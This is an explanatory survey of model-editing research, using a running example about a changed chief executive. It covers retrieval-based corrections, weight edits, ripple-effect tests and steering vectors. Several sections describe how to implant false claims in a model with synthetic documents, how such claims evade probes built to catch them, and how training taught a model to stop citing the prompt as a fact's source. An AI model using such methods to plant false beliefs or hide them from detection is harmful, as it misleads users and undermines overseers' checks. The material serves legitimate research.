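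Other groups have since tested AlphaEdit with free generation, and their edited models did produce usable answers. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* found that its reliability after 3,000 edits was no more than about 65%, with only a small loss of general ability. Ikram and colleagues put reliability at no more than about 70% after the same number of edits, and both figures are close to Ren and colleagues' 69%. At 3,000 edits, then, the evidence supports the claim about general ability fairly well, but not the near-perfect success rates. The two methods that beat AlphaEdit in these comparisons are both forms of fine-tuning, and one of them reached 100,000 edits.

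## Keeping corrected facts outside the weights

A developer can avoid the damage from repeated weight edits by storing each correction outside the weights and supplying it only for questions it applies to. The system then has to recognise those questions.

### From a stored note to an answer

The simplest design keeps corrections as ordinary text and puts the relevant one into the context. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, describe a system of this kind called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). The Norvik correction would pass through it like this:

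1. Someone adds a note to the store: "Daniel Osei became chief executive of Norvik Tools in March 2026, succeeding Anna Berg, who now chairs the board." An embedding model turns the note into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A user asks "Who runs Norvik these days?" The software embeds the question and finds the notes with the highest cosine similarity to it. These might be the note about Osei, one about Norvik's head office and one about the chief executive of Halden Pumps.
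3. The software shows the language model the question and the three notes, and tells it to return the best match, or "no relevant fact" if the notes can't answer the question. The model returns the note about Osei.
4. The software sends the model that note with the question and an instruction to answer from the updated fact. The model answers "Daniel Osei". If no note had matched, it would have received the question alone.

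One note can serve several rows of the change request. The question "Which firm does Daniel Osei run?" contains a name that is also in the note, so the search has a good chance of finding the note, whereas ROME needs a separate edit for the reversed question. The date helps with the question about who ran Norvik three years ago. The question about the chief executive's university is harder because the note doesn't mention a university, so a model that followed the instruction in step 3 literally would reject the note even though it needs it.

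### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

SERAC also stores corrections as text, but a trained classifier decides whether one applies and a second, usually smaller model writes the answer. For a question *x*, the classifier *g* estimates the probability that *x* falls within the scope of each stored edit. If *z* is the edit with the highest probability, then

answer = *h*(*z*, *x*) if *g*(*z*, *x*) ≥ 0.5, and *f*(*x*) otherwise

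where *f* is the original model and *h* is the second model, which reads the edit together with the question. Mitchell and colleagues trained *g* on pairs of edits and questions labelled as in or out of scope, and trained *h* separately to answer from an edit. Neither needs access to the original model's weights. The order of the edits doesn't matter either, since each one just joins the list.

The drawback is that *h* has to answer every question the classifier accepts. It can copy "Daniel Osei" from the edit, but it can name Osei's university only if it learned that in its own training. In a chat product, the style and quality of the answers might also change noticeably whenever *h* took over.

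### GRACE and WISE: switching in stored values

Two other designs act inside the model but keep its original weights. GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, adds a table to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that enters the layer at the last token of the edit prompt, and the value is a vector trained to make the model give the new answer. When a later prompt produces an activation within the radius of the nearest key, the software replaces the layer's output at that token with the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

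If a new edit is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old entry's radius to cover it. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. A small model needed only 137 entries for 1,000 edits, partly because nearby edits with the same answer can share an entry.

The radius can be too small to cover rewordings of the same question. "Who runs Norvik these days?" may produce an activation well outside the radius around the activation for "Who is the chief executive of Norvik Tools?", and the model would then still name Berg. A larger radius would catch more rewordings but also more questions about other things.

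Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, try to get around this by storing edits in a trained copy of an MLP's second matrix. With *W* as the original matrix, *W′* as the copy and *a* as the numbers entering them, the software computes

‖*a*(*W′* − *W*)‖

which measures how differently the two matrices would treat this input. If the result exceeds a threshold, the model uses *W′*, and otherwise it uses *W*. Training pushes the measure up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones, and the threshold is the smallest value among the edits so far. To reduce conflicts between edits, WISE divides them into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the copied weights and merges the results. If each subset contains 20% of the weights, any two share about 4%.

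After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues measured 93% reliability for GRACE but only 8% generalisation. WISE had 77% reliability and 72% generalisation, and both methods had perfect locality. Wang and colleagues used teacher forcing to measure these scores, and both methods did far worse under Yang and colleagues' realistic scoring.

### Missed notes, wrong matches and ignored corrections

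A system can fail to find the right note. With 100 notes in the store, SCR answered 80% of edited questions correctly when it retrieved only the closest note, and 95% when it retrieved three and let the model choose. With 1,000 notes, it scored 76% and 86%. Evidently the right note often ranked second or third, and a larger store held more notes that could outrank it. SERAC's classifier accepted 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of harder questions, such as reversed ones. When the system misses a note, the user gets the old answer with no sign that a correction exists.

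The opposite error is applying a note to the wrong question. In Mitchell and colleagues' fact-checking test, SERAC correctly left alone 99.3% of unrelated claims, but only 70.6% of claims that resembled an edit without following from it. Embedding the edit and the claim separately can make "105,000 coronavirus deaths" and "111,000 coronavirus deaths" look nearly the same. Using a classifier that read the two together reduced the share of changed out-of-scope answers from 24.7% to 7.4%, but took longer.

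SCR seems to make this error too. Ren and colleagues found that 35% of its answers to unrelated questions differed from the original model's when the store held a single note, and more than half did when it held the full set. Since SCR is supposed to send the question alone when nothing matches, the model was probably accepting notes that didn't apply.

Finally, the model may receive the right note and still give the answer it learned in training. To test this, Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's classifier but put the retrieved edit into the original model's prompt instead of passing it to the second model. Success fell from 98.6% to 48.7% on ordinary questions and from 91.3% to 27.8% on harder ones. The model was a version of T5 with 770 million weights, fine-tuned to answer questions from memory, so these results are weak evidence about current chat models.

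More recently, He and colleagues tested two prompting methods, ICE and IKE, that receive the correct fact without having to search for it. Llama 3.1 8B still got 25% of edited questions wrong with ICE, but only 4% with IKE, which adds worked examples. The results don't show how many of ICE's errors came from the model preferring its old answer. IKE's examples also reduced the locality score to 4.7%, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model.

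### Retrieval compared with weight editing

The 2026 ICML study by Ren and colleagues compared SCR with a range of weight-editing methods. SCR had the highest average across the four measures on every model and dataset in the main comparisons. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit came closest to SCR among the weight-editing methods. The table shows both methods' scores on ZsRE questions, with SCR's first.

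| Corrections so far | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% / 83% | 86% / 61% | 16% / 13% | 48% / 9% |
| 500 | 91% / 80% | 83% / 67% | 16% / 11% | 48% / 14% |
| 1,000 | 85% / 74% | 77% / 60% | 17% / 10% | 46% / 13% |
| Full question set | 84% / 69% | 76% / 56% | 16% / 8% | 46% / 9% |

On the full set, SCR led by 15 points for reliability, 20 for generalisation, 8 for locality and 38 for portability. Its lead in reliability hardly grew as corrections were added, because SCR also got worse as its store filled up. The gap between SCR and the other editors did grow, because ROME and MEMIT had collapsed by 1,000 edits.

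Retrieval helps most on portability questions, but SCR still got more than half of them wrong. Better searching would fix only a small part of this, because IKE and ICE, which always receive the right fact, scored only 52% and 54%. Even with the new fact in its prompt, the model often fails to work out what follows from it.

SCR didn't score highest on every measure. With a single correction to Qwen3 14B, it scored 49% for reliability, while ROME scored 68%. Surprisingly, SCR rose to 85% on the full set, where ROME fell to almost zero. On a second dataset, SCR cut Llama 2 7B's locality score from 29.7% to 11.6%, so it can seriously harm unrelated answers even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

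The researchers also tested whole events, such as a founder setting up a company and appointing its chief executive. SCR could store each description unchanged, but the weight-editing methods needed GPT-4o to break it into separate facts first. After all the events had been added, SCR scored 53% for portability on Llama 3.1 8B and AlphaEdit scored 14%.

Combining editing with retrieval worked less well than retrieval alone. When Ren and colleagues gave the AlphaEdit-edited model the same retrieval system, its reliability on the full set was 82%, compared with 84% for SCR on the unedited model, and its portability was 27%, compared with 46%. The edits had apparently made the model worse at reasoning from a fact in its context.

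This isn't conclusive evidence against changing weights, for two reasons. SCR comes from largely the same research group as the study, although the group calls it a reference baseline and not a competitor. More importantly, the study didn't include LocFT-BF, an improved fine-tuning method whose scores after 3,000 ZsRE edits would match or beat SCR's for reliability and generalisation if the tests were comparable. Retrieval's advantage looks hardest to dismiss on portability.

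### Training a model to use corrections

If a model reasons poorly from supplied facts, a developer can train it to use them better. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* introduces one such method, CoT2Edit. Other language models first write step-by-step solutions to questions that depend on a changed fact, which may be stated in one line or included in a longer text. The researchers discard solutions with the wrong final answer and fine-tune the model on the rest, about 3,000 examples at most.

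Reinforcement learning then trains the model on those examples and about 10,000 more. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the response has the required format, and the best responses are added to the training data for the next round. When the model is in use, the software retrieves the closest correction, and the model reasons from it before answering. Updating the name of a chief executive therefore takes a new note but no further training.

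The paper reports 92% accuracy for corrections in longer texts, about 20 percentage points above IKE. With 20,000 to 30,000 stored facts, the model answered 89% of reworded questions correctly. But the method is still fine-tuning and can have the same side effects. Part of the reward also depends on words such as "step" and "knowledge" appearing in the response. A reward that happened to favour certain words gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins.

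Another approach leaves the language model frozen and trains a small model to build its prompt. IKE uses three kinds of example. For Norvik, one would state the new fact, another would reword it, and the third would state a fact that must stay the same, such as who runs Halden Pumps. An earlier system, DR-IKE, used reinforcement learning to learn which examples to choose, but its reward depended only on whether the edit succeeded, so it learned to leave out the examples that protected neighbouring facts.

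Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward to

*r* = *E* − λ₁(1 − *P*) − λ₂(1 − *N*)

where *E*, *P* and *N* are each 1 if the model gets the edited question, its rewording and a neighbouring question right, and 0 if it doesn't. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties. If both are 0.5, a prompt that makes the edit work but spoils the neighbouring answer earns 0.5 instead of 1. The small model adds one example at a time until it chooses to stop.

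On Llama 3.2 3B, this raised edit success from DR-IKE's 87.1% to 91.1%, and the share of neighbouring facts preserved from 41.0% to 63.4%. Success on rewordings fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. The reward was designed to protect neighbouring facts, but more than a third of the answers about them were still wrong.

### What an outside store costs

Retrieval takes almost no time to add a fact but slows down every answer. In Ren and colleagues' test, SCR took 1.75 seconds per question with 1,000 notes, while the model edited with AlphaEdit took 0.83. AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds for each edit, or nearly four hours for 1,000 of them. SCR's extra delay would add up to that editing time after about 15,000 questions, which a busy product could receive in minutes. The notes also take up space in the context, alongside the system prompt and the conversation.

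Somebody also has to maintain the store. When Osei leaves Norvik, adding a new note without removing the old one leaves the search with two conflicting answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a store could grow without limit, and suggest periodically training a copy of the model to reproduce the whole system's answers, then emptying the store. That training would bring back the risks of changing weights. The goblin habit doesn't suit a store, because it can appear in answers to almost any question, and a note that applied to every question would be a system prompt.

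The weights also still contain the old answer, so the model can name Berg whenever the note is missing. Suppose a user asks for a press release about a new Norvik drill. SCR searches only once, before the model starts writing, and the request doesn't mention the chief executive, so the search may not find the note. The model may still include a quotation from the head of the firm and attribute it to Anna Berg.

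## Whether the model uses an implanted fact as knowledge

After an edit to its weights changes the head of Norvik from Anna Berg to Daniel Osei, a model may answer "Daniel Osei" when asked who runs the firm, yet still quote Anna Berg as its head in a press release announcing a drill. Repeating a new answer and reasoning from it are different abilities, and most early tests of editing measured only the first.

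### Ripple effects

One changed fact usually makes others out of date. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects. Their test, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits to facts from the public database Wikidata. Half are real additions that were recent at the time, and half are invented. The test checks six things:

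| Criterion | What it would mean for Norvik |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The firm that Daniel Osei runs is Norvik |
| Composition with the new answer | Norvik's chief executive went to Osei's university |
| Composition with another subject | If Norvik is Halden Pumps' main supplier, Osei runs Halden's main supplier |
| Other names for the subject | Osei also runs "Norvik" and "Norvik Tools Ltd" |
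| Preservation | Adding a board member doesn't remove the others |
| Other relations | Norvik's finance director stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average accuracy with ROME, MEMIT and MEND was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

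In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, 45% avoided the question with words like "unknown", 34.5% were wrong in some new way, and only 20.5% gave the old answer. A tester who only searches the output for Berg's name would miss most of these errors.

After edits with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a popular subject has more facts tied to it, so more has to change.

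*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains, with questions that depend on two to four facts. For example, if Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Before any edit, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly, even though each question had three wordings and a right answer to any one of them was enough. When the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning, the score rose to 19.9%.

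The same paper proposes a remedy, MeLLo, which keeps the corrections in an outside store. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each, and checks every tentative answer against the store. That would help with the question about the Norvik chief executive's university, because "Who is Norvik's chief executive?" becomes a separate question that matches the stored correction.

### Which other answers should change

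These tests assume that someone knows what follows from an edit. The consequences of a real appointment can mostly be checked against the world, but those of an invented fact are often undetermined. If the French actress Danielle Darrieux had been a native English speaker, she might have been born in England, or her parents might have moved to France. Slocum and colleagues give a harder case in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, so either the length of the year would change or some other mechanism would have to preserve it.

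Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) raise the general question in the title of their paper, *Fundamental problems with model editing: How should rational belief revision work in LLMs?* An edit request alone doesn't determine the answer, just as a set of training examples doesn't determine which rule a model learns. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that a question outside the edit has probability zero in the distribution the edited model has to match. The model's answer to that question therefore doesn't affect how well it fits the edit, and depends instead on incidental choices such as the layer and the learning rate.

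A developer can reduce the uncertainty by stating more of the implanted fact's consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025), which describes logical generalisation as the most challenging kind of ripple effect, uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. The description used to generate a set of synthetic documents also states consequences, but in prose.

### Adding "not" to the prompt

A simpler test is to check whether an edited model takes account of the words around the subject. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With each method, they made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, on each of four question sets. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. They then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model had learned the new fact,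 "English" should be one of the least likely next words.

They also turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model whether it was true or false. AlphaEdit's results on Llama were:

| Question set | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
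| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |

The high rates after "is not" are consistent with how these edits work. They tie the new answer to the subject's name, which comes before the word "not". Liu and colleagues also reversed the test by making the edit with the words "is not English". The model then answered "English" to the ordinary prompt 83.0% of the time on MultiCounterFact.

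They conclude that editing relies on shortcuts and that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four sets. The evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest, for two reasons.

First, they don't report how the unedited models completed the negated prompts. If Llama already tended to write "French" after "is not", the edit replaced one wrong continuation with another, and the fault lies partly in how the model handles negation. This is quite possible, since *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models wrongly flagged negated text as containing false claims. Using AlphaEdit to teach them negated facts helped only slightly. These results make the missing comparison more important, but they can't replace it because the models in that study judged text rather than completing it.

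Second, the claim of collapse doesn't fit the results on Wiki-Counterfact. On Llama, all nine methods gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of that set's negated prompts, compared with 65% to 78% of its ordinary ones. But the new answer was still more probable than the old one on 76% to 81% of the negated prompts. The association between the name and the new answer evidently remained, but it usually wasn't strong enough to determine the output. Liu and colleagues see a trade-off between forcing an answer and using the meaning of the prompt. Since the same methods behaved so differently on the other sets, the form of the questions may matter too.

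The poor results on the true-or-false test are harder to attribute to negation, and they were worse on Qwen than on Llama. After MEMIT edits, Qwen gave the new answer to 93.4% of MultiCounterFact prompts but called only 37.3% of the matching statements true. The scoring method lowers the true-or-false figures, though, because Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but kept those it called true before and false afterwards. And AlphaEdit's score on Wiki-Counterfact didn't fall on Llama. The two tests show that many edits fail to carry over to a slightly different task, but they don't rule out better results from editing.

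### Three ways to implant a false claim

Slocum and colleagues measure how far a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in its original training. They call this belief depth, where "belief" is shorthand for three measurable things: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent true statements.

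They tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims were of four kinds:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
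- Plain falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each claim, the researchers compared three methods. The first was a system prompt. A Claude model wrote 20, making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they split a long description of the false claim into single-sentence facts and edited each one into the model. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning.

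| Test | Best system prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Model used most claims | Model seldom used them | Model used most claims |
| Challenge and debate | Model often gave way | Poor | Model mostly held firm, except on plain falsehoods |
| Ordinary truth probe | Most claims looked true | Poor | Most claims looked true |
| Probe built to catch implanted claims | Caught | Caught | Missed the most plausible claims |

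### Using the claim without being asked about it

In the related tasks, the researchers never asked about the claim directly. For example, to test the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded the unclear ones.

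System prompts and training documents both did well, although obvious falsehoods often failed to influence practical tasks such as writing code. The documents' success is more surprising, because a coding task with tools looks nothing like a news article or a textbook page. One model trained on the gravity claim changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

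The variety of the documents mattered mainly for these related tasks. On direct questions, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well.

The results for events that happened after the training data ends are less informative than the other results. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The unedited model already treated these claims as plausible, so its answers often matched them.

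### Why prompts give way under challenge

The differences between prompts and documents appeared when the implanted claim was challenged. In one test, a system message told the model that it had just learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the errors in a text written as if the claim were true. In a third, a Claude model argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

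Models given the claim only in a prompt often dropped it. The original fact is still in the weights, but when the user asks for oven code, nothing brings that fact into conflict with the prompt, and the prompt is the most specific guidance available. Once another message asks for common sense or supplies counterevidence, the context no longer clearly supports the claim, so the model often falls back on the original fact. In a separate experiment, the researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning.

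Part of this is obedience. A model that abandons a planted claim because a system message tells it to use common sense is following an instruction, and the test can't separate that from disbelief. The debate is also harder on a false claim than it would be on a real correction, because the opponent of a false claim has the facts on its side. Still, "Are you sure? I thought Anna Berg ran Norvik" is an ordinary challenge to a prompted fact, and the information in the model's weights would support the user.

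The document-trained models mostly kept to their claims and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent, citing details from the documents. Longer reasoning didn't weaken the implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on six false claims, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. In one case it noted that 350°F is the usual advice but still chose 450°F. The reasoning result is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because the models rarely reversed any conclusion, true or false, that they reached early in their reasoning.

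### Why AlphaEdit did poorly

AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest. Its edits need a short subject and a short object, but the claims in this study were whole stories. A sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough but doesn't say which amendment. Specifying "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" identifies it, but the activation at the end of the subject also reflects all the words before it, so the edit becomes tied to that long phrase and may not take effect without it. Making many different edits for each sentence didn't consistently help.

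AlphaEdit is much better suited to a change of chief executive, because that fact has one subject and one object. This comparison is therefore fairly strong evidence against using AlphaEdit for complicated claims, but weaker evidence about Norvik. The low portability scores that Ren and colleagues measured are more relevant to simple facts, and they are also evidence against using the method.

### Where documents fail

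Training on documents was least reliable when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The unedited model's own probabilities for the true and false versions of a claim predicted much of the outcome, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures. A developer can check those probabilities before training.

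Models usually started to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but adding more documents kept helping with plain falsehoods, which were harder to implant. For one such falsehood, 80% of direct answers fitted the claim when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

Slocum and colleagues examined the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They trained the first probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. It classified most claims implanted by prompts or documents as true, and the facts those claims had replaced as false.

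A stricter probe distinguished between the two methods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. It detected all the false claims except the document-trained ones about events set after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe relied partly on how ordinary the text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does.

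Because of that habit of wording, the trained models also often named the implanted claim when someone asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Anyone writing documents about Osei's appointment should therefore avoid calling it unexpected. Even with the tag and the web text, the models still brought up the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

### Older edits in newer models

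Ye and colleagues argue that the usual tests understate what direct edits can do. Most of these tests give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and check the next words. Chat models learn to reason in conversation, so Ye and colleagues edited false facts into several of them and asked chained questions like this one in ordinary user messages. A judge model scored how well each response agreed with the new fact, and the scores were converted to a 0–100 scale.

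| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME's score of 65.8 on Qwen3.5 averages very uneven results. The judge gave full marks to 56.7% of the responses and zero to 24.2%, so the model usually either completed the whole chain or didn't use the new fact at all.

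In 81.3% of the correct responses, the edited Qwen3.5 stated the first fact and then reasoned to the second, compared with 75% before the edit. This helps explain how such a narrow edit can have wider effects. Once the model has written that Norvik's chief executive is Daniel Osei, his name is in the context, and the model can finish the answer using only what it already knew about him. This stepwise reasoning also fits the improvement that Zhong and colleagues got from step-by-step prompts on GPT-J.

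The same edited models had the serious fault of favouring the edit's new answer when the prompt asked for a different fact about the edited subject. Qwen3.5 edited with ROME did this 67% of the time, so a question about Norvik's finance director could well produce Osei's name. Ye and colleagues trace part of this problem to the learning rate of 0.5 that ROME and MEMIT use in the search for the new value, and that most later methods copied. This rate pushes the value far outside the range the model normally produces. Reducing it to 0.01 in MEMIT gave better results on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a more elaborate method designed to prevent this kind of overreach.

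Step-by-step reasoning can also undo an edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) calls it "epistemic dissonance" when a model asserts the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it. The paper proposes self-distillation, a form of training on the model's own output, as a remedy. Ren and colleagues saw much the same pattern in an edited reasoning model that started with the new answer and ended with another. A test that checks only up to the first mention of Osei would count such a response as a success.

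### Facts tied to the text around them

Fine-tuning can make a fact depend on its context in another way. Suppose a developer trains a model on Norvik's annual report, which mentions Osei's appointment in the sixth paragraph. The model learns to predict his name after five paragraphs about sales and factories, but users will ask about him without those paragraphs in the prompt.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could learn a fact from a passage but need the original text to produce it. They trained the models on passages containing several facts and asked about each fact in turn. Answers about facts late in a passage scored up to 38% lower on a measure of meaning and up to 56% lower on a measure of shared wording. When the researchers put the earlier part of the passage before the question,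 after checking that it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

They also prove, for a much simplified transformer, that one step of gradient descent can produce this result. The step links the new answer to the combined signal from the relevant word and the other context. Without that context, the signal changes and the model gives the old answer.

Two obvious fixes failed. Splitting the passages into sentences helped a little with late facts but hurt early ones, probably because a sentence that begins with "he" no longer says who he is. Paraphrasing the passages made recall worse throughout. Their own method, COIN, adds a penalty during training:

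average over positions *t* of KL( *P*(next token | all earlier text) ‖ *P*(next token | last *k* tokens) )

COIN penalizes the model for making different predictions from a short stretch of text and from the whole passage. A second penalty protects the model's other abilities. COIN reduced the model's dependence on context by 45.2% and raised editing success by about a quarter.

This may be part of why synthetic documents work. The text before the fact varies across thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages, so the model can't come to need one particular opening to recall the fact. Paraphrases of one description present the same facts in much the same context, and they did poorly in both studies.

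### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Implanting facts with synthetic documents requires a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a model to treat any new fact in a marked field of the system prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts and some true ones, stating each document's fact in that field.

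A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. The original model often acted on a fact in the field but nearly always cited the prompt, so its success rate on simple questions was 9%. The rate on facts that weren't in the training data rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. This measure exaggerates the gain for someone who only wants an answer to name the right chief executive, since they may not care whether the model cites its instructions.

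On questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It did worse when a question assumed the true fact or when the user insisted twice that its answer was wrong. It also did less well with facts about events after its training data, which would include the appointment of a new chief executive, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

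Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from citing the prompt. This raised its scores, including under push-back, though there it still scored below the document-trained models. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of success, so the model may have learned not to mention the source without treating the fact differently. For an independent check, they decoded the activations into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely in the trained model, even before reinforcement learning.

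One clear advantage of the single round of training was that the model kept most of its ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. The 25 comparison models, trained on each fact separately, became worse at this. Sutradhar and Roger nevertheless regard the method as a research tool for testing models' behaviour, and don't recommend it for models in public use.

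## Changing a habit from inside the model

ROME requires a subject and a right answer, which the goblin habit lacks. But when a model writes about goblins, its activations differ on average from those during its ordinary answers. Steering shifts the activations along that difference while the model runs, and other methods try to make a similar change by editing the weights.

### Making a steering vector

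Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts meant to bring it out and five meant to produce the opposite or something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples, and recorded the activations at layer 15. The steering vector is

*z* = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

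When the model later answers a user, the software changes the hidden state *h* at that layer to

*h′* = *h* + α*z*

The strength α is positive to bring the behaviour out and negative to suppress it.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. Two answers with goblins give (2, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 2), so their mean is (3, 1, 3). Two answers without goblins give (0, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 1), so their mean is (1, 2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the steering vector (2, −1, 1). With α = −1, a state of (3, 1, 3) moves to (1, 2, 2), the mean without goblins. With α = −0.5, it moves half as far, to (2, 1.5, 2.5).

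The same vector also acts on answers that had no goblins. At α = −1, it moves a state of (1, 2, 2) to (−1, 3, 1), well away from both sets of examples. This is one reason steering can damage answers that needed no correction.

The vector also includes everything else that differed between the two sets of examples. If the goblin answers were more playful than the others, subtracting the vector will also make the model less playful. The best examples are therefore pairs of answers that are almost identical except for the creature.

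Nobody can calculate the right strength in advance. Bas and Novak tried strengths (α) from 1 to 20 and found that most behaviours grew stronger at first, then weakened as the text became incoherent. The distance between the positive and negative examples barely predicted how well a vector would work (a correlation of −0.045). Using more examples did help. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger sets could be used at higher strengths before the quality of the text collapsed.

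### Steering some tokens more than others

A system prompt also changes activations, and researchers can measure the change by comparing the model's activations on the same answer with and without the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The usual steering vector instead makes the same change at every token.

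Their method, PSR, adjusts the strength at each token:

*h′* = *h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *c*) · *z*

Training chooses *w*, *c* and *z*. In one version, it chooses them so that the changes resemble those a successful prompt makes. In the three-number example, let *w* = (1, 0, 0), *c* = −1 and α = −0.5. The middle term is 2 for the goblin state (3, 1, 3), which still moves to (1, 2, 2). It is 0 for the state (1, 2, 2), which no longer moves.

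Heyman and Vandeputte report that PSR beats earlier steering methods and compares well with prompting on two of their three tests. Later measurements of its side effects are less favourable.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Instead of collecting examples of a habit, an operator can look for a direction that someone has already found and labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts:

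*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + ...

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current activation, and *b* is a constant. There can be millions of directions, but training penalises using many at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction and its strength a feature, and label it from the texts that activate it most. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, found features for behaviours such as backtracking in a reasoning model. To steer with a feature, the software adds a multiple of its direction *d* to the hidden state.

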